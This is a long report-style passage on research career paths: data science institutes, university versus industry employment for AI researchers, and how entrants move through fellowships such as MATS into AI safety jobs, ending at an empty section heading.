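The Moore and Sloan foundations tried to create a new kind of university career for people who did research, worked on software and advised other scientists. *New Collaboration for New Education* (Muilenburg and Ruttenberg, 2019) reports that the foundations committed $37.8 million to "data science environments" at the University of Washington, New York University and the University of California, Berkeley. The average was $12.6 million per university, close to what Boston University received from Whitaker.

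The money supported institutes instead of new departments. Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments' *Creating Institutional Change* (2025) describes posts in which data scientists could pursue their own research alongside software work and consulting for others. They worked in shared spaces that no department controlled. The Association of Research Libraries (2019) notes that the institutes took care not to compete with existing departments, particularly computer science, engineering and statistics. This probably made the institutes easier to set up, since a statistics department has less reason to oppose a group that won't take its students.

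The posts appealed to people who might otherwise have left universities. In a study of academic data scientists, Abt Associates (2019) found that many had doctorates and wanted to stay in academia, but had lost interest in the tenure track or never wanted it. A few had left companies to look for more interesting work. The data scientists' job titles varied widely, which could make it hard for another university to tell how senior an applicant was.

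All three institutes outlived the grant, although Washington's had existed before it. The programme also led to the Academic Data Science Alliance, which has published a guide to help universities hire and keep data scientists. It is less clear how many individual posts survived, because the Abt study appeared in 2019, too early to show who still had a job several years after the foundations' money ran out. The Software Sustainability Institute's *So you want to start a data science institute* identifies consistent funding, a good working culture and defined career paths as crucial to keeping such groups going. Of these, funding is the easiest for a university to promise at the start and then fail to provide.

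### Comparing the routes

An independent institute has the most freedom over whom it hires. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute opened its Janelia Farm campus in 2006, outside any university, to study nervous systems and develop new imaging methods. Harvard's Wyss Institute, launched in 2009, later became a separate non-profit organisation owned by the university to gain more control over matters such as hiring and salaries. Its main donor had made this a condition of further funding, which shows how much an institute's freedom from university rules can depend on one person.

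The table compares the four routes. The ratings are judgements based on a few cases, and local rules could change any of them.

| Route | Cost to the funder | Speed | Permanence | Freedom to change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | High, often with a building | Several years | High while students keep enrolling | Low |
| Joint appointment | A few years' salary and start-up costs | About a year if both departments agree | High after tenure | Moderate, within what both departments value |
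| Independent institute | High and continuing | Fast once the money is available | Depends on the donor or endowment | High |
| Staff scientist post | Salary, partly recovered from users | Months for a post, years for a career ladder | Good if the university guarantees the salary | Moderate, but users' needs come first |

Joint appointments look like the best value for a funder with a few million dollars, if the university settles the terms of promotion in advance. The agreement should name the committee that will decide on promotion, limit the person's total teaching and committee work, and specify how the committee will count software, datasets and middle authorship. It should also specify who pays the salary once the grant ends. Staff scientist posts are better where a field mainly needs people to build tools or run experiments for others, but the university should fund at least two grades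 from the start.

### When to found a department

The case for a department is that its members decide whom to hire and promote. Most of the problems British bioinformaticians described arose because people in other disciplines were judging their work. A department can also keep experienced researchers together to train the next group, and universities are reluctant to close departments.

The permanence of these posts is a drawback while a field is still working out its methods. A new department may hire ten professors within a few years, and they will design the courses and choose most of the later recruits. Many of them will still be there 25 years later, even if their methods have gone out of date. Biomedical engineering may have had this problem. Many of its departments were made up largely of researchers who worked with cells, tissues and biological materials, while companies were still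 making devices from metal, silicon and polymers. The professors may have been ahead of industry, but their students needed jobs at the time. A bioinformatics department built around sequence databases would have had little of its own to teach once ordinary biologists could manage such databases themselves.

If enrolment pays for a department's posts, professors have a reason to keep admitting students even when the job market for graduates weakens. A university can reduce this pressure by offering a master's degree or a few optional courses before it creates an undergraduate major. It can then see whether outside employers hire the graduates, and at what pay.

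No one seems to have compared fields that founded departments early with similar fields that waited, so the best time to found one is uncertain. By 2004, Arizona State University had put 80 to 85 life scientists, historians, philosophers and others into a single school with six internal groups. The groups had no separate budgets, and members could move between them every year. Placing a new field's permanent posts in a broad school like this would make the timing matter less, because its professors could change groups and keep their jobs if the speciality faded.

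## Industry as an employer: pay, volatility and the loss of teachers

Companies can often hire a researcher within months, while a university can take years to create a permanent post. In some fields, companies have become the main employer. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues matched publication records to US employment records for 42,000 researchers in artificial intelligence. In 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001.

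A company job usually pays far more than a fellowship and has no fixed end date. In AI it also comes with computing power that few universities can buy. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

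In return, the company usually decides which problems its researchers work on and what they may publish. It can also end a project or a job when its budget shrinks. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies finding that AI research, especially by companies, increasingly concentrated on a limited number of tasks and methods. A new researcher with an unusual interest may therefore have few companies to choose from.

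### The price of being allowed to publish

It is hard to tell from average salaries how much pay scientists give up for academic freedom, because the best scientists may get both high pay and freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. If one employer offers a biologist $60,000 and lets her publish, and another offers her $80,000 but does not, her ability cannot explain the difference.

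Stern surveyed biologists, most of them postdocs, who were finishing a search for a permanent job in 1998 and 1999. He compared 166 research job offers made to 66 people. Offers that allowed publication paid about 25% less than other offers to the same person. The difference almost vanished when he did not account for who had received each offer, which suggests that stronger scientists got offers with both good pay and permission to publish.

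The 25% figure is uncertain because more than 90% of the offers allowed publication, leaving only about a dozen that did not. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs. Still, offers with stronger incentives to publish came with lower pay, even outside universities. When an entrant compares two salaries, the higher one may partly compensate for doing work that nobody outside the company will see.

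### What a postdoc costs someone who ends up in industry

Many scientists reach industry only after several years as a postdoc. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, used repeated national surveys of 10,402 people who received American biomedical doctorates between 1980 and 2010. About 80% started their careers as postdocs. Ten years after the doctorate, 35% of the employed former postdocs worked in industry, and only 27% had tenured or tenure-track research posts.

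Kahn and Ginther found that former postdocs in industry earned about $240,000 (21%) less over the first 15 years after the doctorate than people in industry who had skipped the postdoc, after allowing for differences in ability, background and field. Much of the loss probably came during the postdoc. In the first four years, the median salary was $44,724 for people who started in a postdoc and $73,662 for those who went straight to work, which adds up to a difference of about $116,000. Afterwards, the salaries of the two groups in industry slowly converged.

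Former postdocs' lower pay does not necessarily mean that companies regarded the postdoc as worthless. Ten years after the doctorate, someone who spent four of those years as a postdoc has four years' less company experience than someone who went straight into industry, and might earn as much as others hired at the same time. Some former postdocs may also have accepted lower pay for more scientific freedom, as Stern's biologists seem to have done. But there was no sign that the extra training paid for itself within 15 years.

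Sauermann and Roach (2016) surveyed 5,928 PhD students at 39 American universities in 2010, and again in 2013, to learn why people take postdocs. In the life sciences, 79% planned to do one. More than a third of the students planning a postdoc did not rate a research-focused faculty job as their most attractive career. Many life scientists also thought they needed a postdoc for industry, with 78% believing that a company research job required at least a year of one. Some companies may well have required it, but 44% of the working PhDs in Kahn and Ginther's study who had skipped the postdoc were in industry ten years later.

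Other people took a postdoc because they had difficulty finding another job, which was the most common reason among those who had not planned one in 2010. Students judged their chances in universities well. Those in the life sciences guessed that 14.75% of PhDs held a tenure-track post five years after graduating, when the latest published figure was 14.3%. But 34% of life-science postdocs reported a severe lack of information about research careers in established firms, and 42% about start-ups, compared with 4% for academic research careers.

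The number of American postdocs roughly quadrupled between 1979 and 2019, growing much faster than the number of faculty or graduate students, according to *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025). The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, puts the NIH's current base pay for a new postdoc at $61,008 and reports that only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs.

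Some people go into industry because they prefer it to academia. Inside Higher Ed describes a study in which Roach and Sauermann followed 854 PhD students through their training. They attributed declining interest in academic careers mainly to changes in what students wanted from a job and in how they judged their own research ability. Introducing students to company researchers before they apply for postdocs could save some students several years.

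### How machine learning researchers moved to companies

The pay gap is much wider in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. Between 2011 and 2021, male AI researchers in the United States earned an average of $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Women earned $113,000 and $77,000. By 2021, the best-paid 1% earned about $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 in universities.

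Offers have since gone far higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Averages are a better guide for someone entering the field. Akcigit and colleagues also found that AI researchers who moved from a university to a company earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23% more across all sciences.

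The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it was 6.6% in 2021. These figures overstate the loss of teachers because Akcigit and colleagues counted anyone with a published paper as a researcher. A PhD student who graduates and joins Google is therefore counted as leaving academia, although most PhD students were never going to stay at their university.

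Companies recruit many people before they become professors. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% to 47%. The share joining one of six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%.

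Miserocchi and colleagues examined how companies choose recruits by studying about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes its referees' scores, so the researchers could compare accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had scored similarly. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about three percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. A single public paper can therefore help an entrant get a company job as well as an academic one.

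Companies also hire established professors. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. More recently, The Atlantic made a rough count and found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

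The hiring has spread beyond computer science. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic recruited three prominent economists who study AI's effect on jobs, and a University of Toronto mathematician announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Two professors at Stanford's business school are away this year, and its dean told Business Insider that she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026).

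### What a field loses with a professor

When a company hires a professor, the field loses the students that professor would have trained. Engineering professors produce an average of 7.8 PhDs over a 20-year career, according to Larson and colleagues, so one who leaves halfway through would have trained about four more. The field loses less than one of those PhDs if the university fills the post after two years with someone equally productive, but it loses all four, and any students they would later have taught, if the post is never filled.

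To test whether departures harmed students, Gofman and Jin counted how many graduates went on to found AI start-ups. They compared universities that lost more tenured AI professors four to six years before a class graduated with universities that lost fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in departures was associated with almost 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding for their companies. More recent departures had no significant effect, possibly because students had already learned from those professors.

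This is fairly good evidence that the professors' knowledge mattered. The universities produced no fewer founders of other information technology companies, so a general decline probably doesn't explain the result. The effect was also stronger among graduates with master's degrees or doctorates, and when the departing professors worked in deep learning, the newest part of the subject. But few students start companies, and the study does not show how many became good researchers or found jobs.

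The public also loses access to some of the work. In the third year after moving to industry, AI researchers published about 64% fewer papers than similar people who had moved between universities, while their number of patents rose more than sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six large companies reduce published research by about 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They caution that some researchers may have published more than usual just before moving, to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the later fall.

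Some of the missing papers might have helped outsiders check what companies were doing. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if too many professors and students leave universities.

### Do departures also help?

A company can put a professor's ideas to use much faster than a university can. Researchers who joined the six large companies also produced more highly cited papers in AI after moving, but fewer in the rest of computer science. Company researchers also train junior colleagues, though the training does not lead to a degree.

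Some people also return to universities with new knowledge. About 70% of those who left academia for industry were still in industry within five years, so up to 30% may have gone back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the ideal cycle, but he expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there. According to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Gonzalez thinks researchers who have used a company's computers would find it very hard to return to students with little equipment. The 70% figure cannot show whether he is right, because it comes from data that end in 2021.

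Well-paid jobs may draw students into a subject, much as Searls thought company hiring had drawn universities into bioinformatics. Gofman and Jin found no sign that professors' departures deterred talented students. The number of prestigious AI fellowship winners who began a PhD at a university did not fall after professors left. This does not show that the departures attracted students.

The strongest part of the case is that each departure can open a post for someone younger. University AI research does not seem to have shrunk. Akcigit and colleagues' data include about 7,500 industry researchers in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. The share working in industry implies that universities had roughly 8,000 in the first period and probably more in the second. But PhD students and adjunct staff made up a growing part of the total, so the number of permanent academics could still have fallen.

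When a faculty member leaves for industry, the harm depends mainly on how soon the university can replace them. A large department with 200 applicants for each post may recover within a year or two. A new field with few experienced researchers may have no equally good candidate, and it can no longer train the students who would have filled the gap later.

### Is a company job less secure than a chain of fellowships?

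No one seems to have published layoff rates for company researchers that could be compared with renewal rates for fellows. Kahn and Ginther found that unemployment ten years after the doctorate was low, at 1.6% for former postdocs and 0.8% for those who had skipped the postdoc, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover every kind of employer. The 70% who stayed in industry include anyone who lost a job at one company and found another, so that figure is better evidence of how secure work is across the industry than of how secure any particular job is.

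Suppose a research fellow has a two-year award and a 60% chance of winning another each time one ends. To stay funded for six years, the fellow must win two more awards, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A company researcher with a 10% risk of losing the job each year has a 53% chance of keeping it for six years. The two positions would be equally secure if the company researcher's yearly risk were about 16%.

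A fellow knows from the start when the fellowship will end and can look for work months ahead, but a company may give its researchers only a few weeks' notice. Companies also tend to cut jobs at the same time, so people with the same skills compete for the remaining openings. Company demand for bioinformaticians had fallen by 2003, and recruitment of young AI researchers from universities dropped sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, though it later more than recovered. More than half of the AI researchers in American industry in 2011–2021 were born abroad, and some may have had visas that depended on their jobs.

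University jobs are not secure either. After cuts to US research, foreign universities are now recruiting American scientists with promises of stable funding, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026).

Researchers in industry can also keep their jobs but lose their research projects. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize. Two years later, the Financial Times reported, as relayed by 凤凰网, that most of the original paper's authors had been reassigned within the past year and almost a quarter of its full-time core authors had left Google. Google replied that its science team had broadened its work without changing direction. Scientists with that record have plenty of choices, but a junior colleague who had worked only on the old project might not.

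An open-ended company job is probably safer than a series of fellowships for someone with skills many employers want. The advantage is smaller for a specialist whose work interests only one or two companies.

### Sharing researchers between companies and universities

In a joint post, a researcher works for a company and keeps a part-time university position. At the average salaries for male AI researchers, a post split equally between company and university would pay about $125,000, a third more than the university salary alone. The university saves half a salary but loses about half of the researcher's teaching and supervision, so it should spend the saving on another teacher. Each employer normally directs its own part of the research. The contract should specify who owns an idea that could have come from either job, and whether students may work on the company's projects.

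It is unclear whether joint posts are becoming more common. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, though these figures exclude much consulting work. Fortune (2025) reports that, before the release of ChatGPT, leading AI companies often let established academics keep a part-time university post. Some professors have seen no change since then, while one at New York University says competition for talent has made the arrangement rarer.

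Paid placements suit students better. A PhD student might spend six months at a company and then return to finish the degree. At the same average salary, this would cost the company about $79,000, although many companies would pay a student less. The university pays little, but the student may graduate later. The company controls the project, so the supervisor should agree with the company beforehand which results can go into the thesis. A placement also gives students information about company research while they can still change their plans. Many of Sauermann and Roach's postdocs lacked this information.

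A company that hires a professor could also pay for a replacement. A five-year post at $200,000 a year would cost $1 million, while a permanent one would need a $5 million endowment. Meta's reported offer to a single researcher would cover 50 such endowments. The university should choose the post's holder, who should then choose the research and publish freely. If the company has to renew the money every few years, the holder may avoid topics that could annoy it. Tiku reports that some observers have a similar worry about the economists who joined AI companies. An endowment costs more but largely removes this pressure.

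Giving researchers the right to publish costs a company the least money. The company has to pay for reviewing papers and risks rivals learning something useful, but Stern's results suggest that it may be able to hire good scientists for less. It can still choose which problems its staff work on. A contract could, for example, give the company 60 days to apply for patents and remove confidential details before the researcher publishes. Entrants should ask for such a clause before they accept the job.

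## How people enter alignment research in 2026 and where they get stuck

Most people who want to become alignment researchers now go through a fellowship before they get a job. Charities and AI companies run these fellowships, mostly outside universities, and newcomers usually take a course and do a part-time project first. People in the field tend to call all this "AI safety", which also covers AI policy and the security of AI systems, so there are few figures for alignment researchers alone.

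### From a first course to a full-time fellowship

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, describes the usual order of programs. The first is a five- or six-day course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which introduces the main risks and areas of research. People who have never worked with language models can then learn to do so at ARENA, a free four- to five-week bootcamp in London, or study its materials at home. The next step is a part-time online project with a mentor, which is unpaid but leaves time for a job. SPAR, the largest of these schemes, accepts about 20% of people who apply to three to five of its projects.

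The last step before a job is a paid, full-time fellowship that usually lasts about three months. By the guide's rough estimate, these fellowships accept between 3% and 10% of applicants, and the typical successful applicant already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or an equivalent achievement. Many people will need several part-time projects in a row to reach that level. Moving into the field typically takes a year or more, according to the guide.

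The largest and best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200, plus housing and weekday meals. Each week they meet their mentor for at least an hour, and most also see a research manager. Some fellows then continue for another six or 12 months with a stipend, housing and computing, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied for this extension got it. Pay has risen quickly from the $15,000 that summer 2026 fellows received for the same 12 weeks.

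MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 2,210 people completed applications in that summer round and about 120, or about 5%, received offers. Three cohorts earlier, 878 people had applied. An AI model removed the clearly unsuitable applications and scored the rest, and mentors chose from about 600 people. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, so at 120 fellows each it would train about 360 people annually.

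Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, gives the terms of several similar programmes.

| Fellowship | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $19,200, housing, weekday meals |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, help with travel |
| ERA | Cambridge, England | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport |
| Astra | Berkeley | Five months | $8,400 a month |

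AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic's took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, an acceptance rate below 1.6%. More than 40% of its first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of the programme's page. OpenAI is running a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027.

Applying takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours, including 13 on questions set by individual mentors. If the roughly 2,090 unsuccessful applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had spent only four hours each, the total would be more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

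### Thousands of fellows and perhaps 1,100 jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and reported, from their own then-unpublished research, that many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The fellowship total probably adds up places across programmes, so a person who completes two fellowships in a year would count twice.

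Many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. Their staff may have found too few suitable candidates or set their standards too high. Zurek points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. Programmes therefore probably reject some people who would have done well.

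The latest public headcount of people employed in the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website.

This method misses people who do alignment research at organisations that do not describe themselves that way, including some university and Chinese groups. The counts for listed groups can also be too low. The analysis counted 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, while a member of the group put its technical staff at about 18. Other errors make the total too high. One version of the list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also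 counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a member thought perhaps only a quarter of the work was relevant.

In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to make a fuller map of the field, with a formal report to follow. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) explain why people are hard to count. The count left out the contractor. It listed one person in a senior role at four organisations, because funders often become advisers or leaders of the groups they support. Another charity manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, who could be counted both by the charity and by their own group.

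These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people the field can hire each year. The 2025 analysis found that technical jobs grew by about 21% a year and non-technical jobs by 30%, which would add about 280 jobs a year. If 8% of staff also left the field each year, as in the earlier example, there would be about 360 openings, or one for every six or seven fellows. Even if the headcount missed half of all jobs, there would be only about one opening for every three fellows.

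The real odds could be better, because new money was arriving in 2026, so jobs may have grown faster than in earlier years, and because some fellows are students who will go back to their degrees. But fellows will also compete for openings with experienced people from outside and with fellows from previous years who are still looking.

### Do fellows stay in the field?

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. When recruiting for summer 2026, it reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. By December 2026, it put the share working directly in the field at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026.

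The two figures cover different groups, so the drop does not show that earlier alumni have left the field. If people who finished in 2025 make up a third of the larger group, and 80% of the earlier alumni are still in the field, then an overall figure of 75% would mean that about 65% of the 2025 alumni are in it. The 2025 alumni have had less time to find jobs, and some may be finishing degrees, but they may also have faced a harder job market. Neither percentage separates lasting posts from further fellowships.

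In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay independently examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships in technical research, policy or journalism. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay warns that this figure was a quick estimate, made with AI tools and personal judgement and without a formal definition of working in the field. Clay also roughly estimated that 4.5% had gone to leading AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams.

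The profiles came from LinkedIn and included only people who had listed their fellowship there. Someone who tried the field for three months and returned to banking has less reason to list it than someone who stayed. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, the share of all alumni still in the field could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable, because they required less judgement. Of the 647 people, 80 had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 did one afterwards. Since 139 had done at least one other fellowship, 13 must have done one both before and after. Among MATS fellows, 6.9% went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows. These percentages are probably too low, because the dataset included people still in their fellowships, who had not yet had a chance to do another.

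A second fellowship can be a sensible step. One reader of Clay's analysis compared fellowships to funding for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. But some people who take a second fellowship would have preferred a job, and the dataset doesn't show which ones.

The 80% figures are also a poor guide to what will happen to the 2026 fellows. MATS trained 446 people in its first four years, while several times as many were due to finish fellowships across the field in 2026 alone. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed, they would add 1,600 people to a field that had about 1,100 jobs the year before. Either the estimate of 1,100 is much too low, or many of these fellows will move to another fellowship or leave the field.

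### Employers want people they do not have to train

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He concluded that the field has many able junior researchers but few people senior enough to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision, even when they have the money to hire more staff. Many able applicants therefore cannot get a first job where they would learn to work independently.

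A bad hire would take up the same scarce time, so employers rely mostly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students. A fellowship helps by giving an entrant a mentor whose opinion employers know how to interpret. Teichman suggests that every mentor complete a standard evaluation when a fellow leaves.

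The employers disagreed about how long they need to judge someone. Some said a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Juniors faced other obstacles besides supervision. A few large organisations had room for more of them but could not get approval for the posts. AI companies also use their own engineers to fill many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products, because people cannot learn that work elsewhere. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall further as AI systems took over more of it.

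MATS describes the results as a summary of impressions, not a count. It chose the organisations itself, and only a minority of the interviews concerned policy jobs. It also runs the kind of programme that supplies trusted references, so it has an interest in concluding that such references matter. Still, interviewees criticised the length of these programmes, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite.

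METR, a charity in Berkeley that tests the abilities of new AI models, seems to fit this account. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people, and that it would ideally be many times larger. At the time it had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese report of the interview. A salary that high is aimed at people with rare skills, so the shortage does little to improve a new fellow's chances of being hired.

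Job advertisements also suggest that few positions are open to people early in their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. It classed 6% of them, or about four jobs, as early-career, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Anthropic's job board, which the snapshot counted separately because most of its jobs are not in safety, had a similar share of early-career jobs.

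The snapshot counted a job as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Some of the four may therefore have been fellowships rather than lasting posts. But most of the jobs without a senior title did not indicate seniority, and only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years, with a median of four. Some of the unlabelled jobs might well have gone to a strong beginner.

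The snapshot also covered only one day and only organisations with a public feed of vacancies. It suggests that early entry is even harder than the count implies, because employers fill many senior posts through their networks without advertising them. But a mentor who hires a fellow directly at the end of a project may not advertise that job either, so the count could also miss junior openings.

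### Experienced people get stuck too

In 2026 interviews, 18 professionals from other careers described their serious efforts to enter AI safety. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields that included law, government, healthcare and technology. The interviewers also spoke to seven organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs.

One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, with eight hours of work tests. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance, yet several interviewees said that jobs in the field stayed open for months.

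Part of the problem was that employers had difficulty judging experience from outside the field, as three organisations acknowledged. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test applicants' values but depended on familiarity with the field's events, programmes and vocabulary. An experienced hospital manager could fail such a test without being any worse at the job.

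Employers had some reason to be cautious. One found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. Recruiters also received applications, apparently written with AI, that matched the job description almost perfectly but described experience the applicant could not discuss on a call. Employers may therefore trust a referral more than a CV, which again favours insiders.

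At least three of the 18 participants had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Seven no longer thought it sustainable to keep trying, and five had started their own projects, such as a consultancy. Three had won career transition grants or paid fellowships. These interviews are good evidence of how the process can go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because most participants came forward after the interviewers published an article about problems with hiring in the field, and the published totals do not separate those who had already found work from those still trying.

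New programmes could reduce the cost for some senior people. The Anthropic Residency, announced for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, pays participants at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 to work at the company for six weeks to six months. Even at the lower rate, six weeks pays about $40,000, twice the stipend for 12 weeks at MATS. MATS also has a residency, which lasts six to 24 months and pays salaries of $155,000 to $285,000, but it is limited to 30 people a year. Both residencies are for people who want to do research, so they would not help most of the lawyers and managers interviewed.

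### Too many researchers and too few managers?

Some of the hardest jobs to fill are in running organisations. People in the field use "generalists" to mean staff who manage programmes, recruit, handle operations or found new groups. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event for people interested in these jobs, contrasts research vacancies that attract dozens of qualified applicants with other vacancies that often attract only a few.

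According to Zurek, generalist vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any meet the employer's expectations. Organisations want someone with years of management experience who also knows the field and shares its aims, but they tend to find people with only one or the other. Leaving such a post empty can hold up the rest of the organisation, since a good head of operations may make it possible to hire several more researchers. Research managers are especially scarce, although they do not need to be outstanding researchers.

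Critics blame the fellowships. By one count in 2025, more than 20 full-time programmes trained people for AI safety, but only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. A talented organiser therefore has little chance of gaining the credential that employers recognise. Someone with strong research skills gets the fellowship, the contacts and the trust, and may later manage people without much talent for it. Researchers also tend to get better pay and more recognition, which gives young organisers another reason to apply for research posts.

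One experienced hiring manager disagreed, and would choose a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager over a technology company manager with a business degree. The hiring manager argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but someone without a technical background cannot easily learn to judge which research deserves priority. This argument is strong for jobs leading research teams, but much weaker for jobs in finance, recruitment or running a training programme.

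People also disagree about how long an outsider needs to learn about the field. Several organisation leaders thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, but a former head of a national AI safety group doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. If the leaders are right, employers could solve much of the problem by hiring from other fields and setting aside a month for reading and introductions. Environmental groups, trade unions and public health agencies employ people who know how to build organisations, and some readers of Zurek's review thought employers had not looked hard enough there.

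Not every organisation has the problem. The leader of one small research group said operations hiring was not among its main difficulties, because a referral had filled its last vacancy. Zurek also warns that much of the published evidence comes from MATS and a few other sources, so accounts that seem to agree may rest on the same conversations. The shortage of experienced managers is probably real, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how many the field needs.

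Programmes have begun to respond. MATS added a track in 2026 for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and Astra has accepted people on a similar track. GovAI, an institute for AI policy research, offers a summer fellowship in London for people interested in communications, operations and programme management. These are small compared with the research fellowships, and their graduates will still be junior. A 24-year-old who finishes one could become a useful programme manager but will not fill a head of operations vacancy next year.

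### The case for training more researchers anyway

Even people who worry about the shortage of managers often want more research training. Zurek concludes that new programmes would still be worth having if they recruited more senior people or trained them for specific gaps, such as the security of AI systems. Nearly half of the jobs AI companies had posted on one specialist board required information security skills, but very few programmes taught them.

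MATS argues that the field should produce more researchers who can set a new direction, instead of only adding people to existing projects. Some of these researchers create jobs for others. MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex among the organisations its alumni have co-founded, and these three had a combined staff of 29 in the 2025 headcount. That is small compared with 446 former fellows, but it leaves out the other organisations that alumni started, and each new group may eventually supply mentors.

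Turning good people away is also wasteful. Selection is unreliable and some fellowships have unused places, so a programme could take a few more applicants without lowering its standards much. A fellowship might be the only way for a physicist with no contacts in the field to get a reference that employers trust.

These are good reasons to fund some kinds of training, but not to expand every programme. A fellowship for recent graduates adds to the group that employers say they cannot supervise. It also takes up the time of scarce supervisors, since MATS needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Training an experienced engineer who could supervise others within a year or two would do more to relieve the shortage. The high share of MATS alumni who stayed in the field is better evidence for this kind of selective programme than for a large one for beginners.

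### How many people are stranded?

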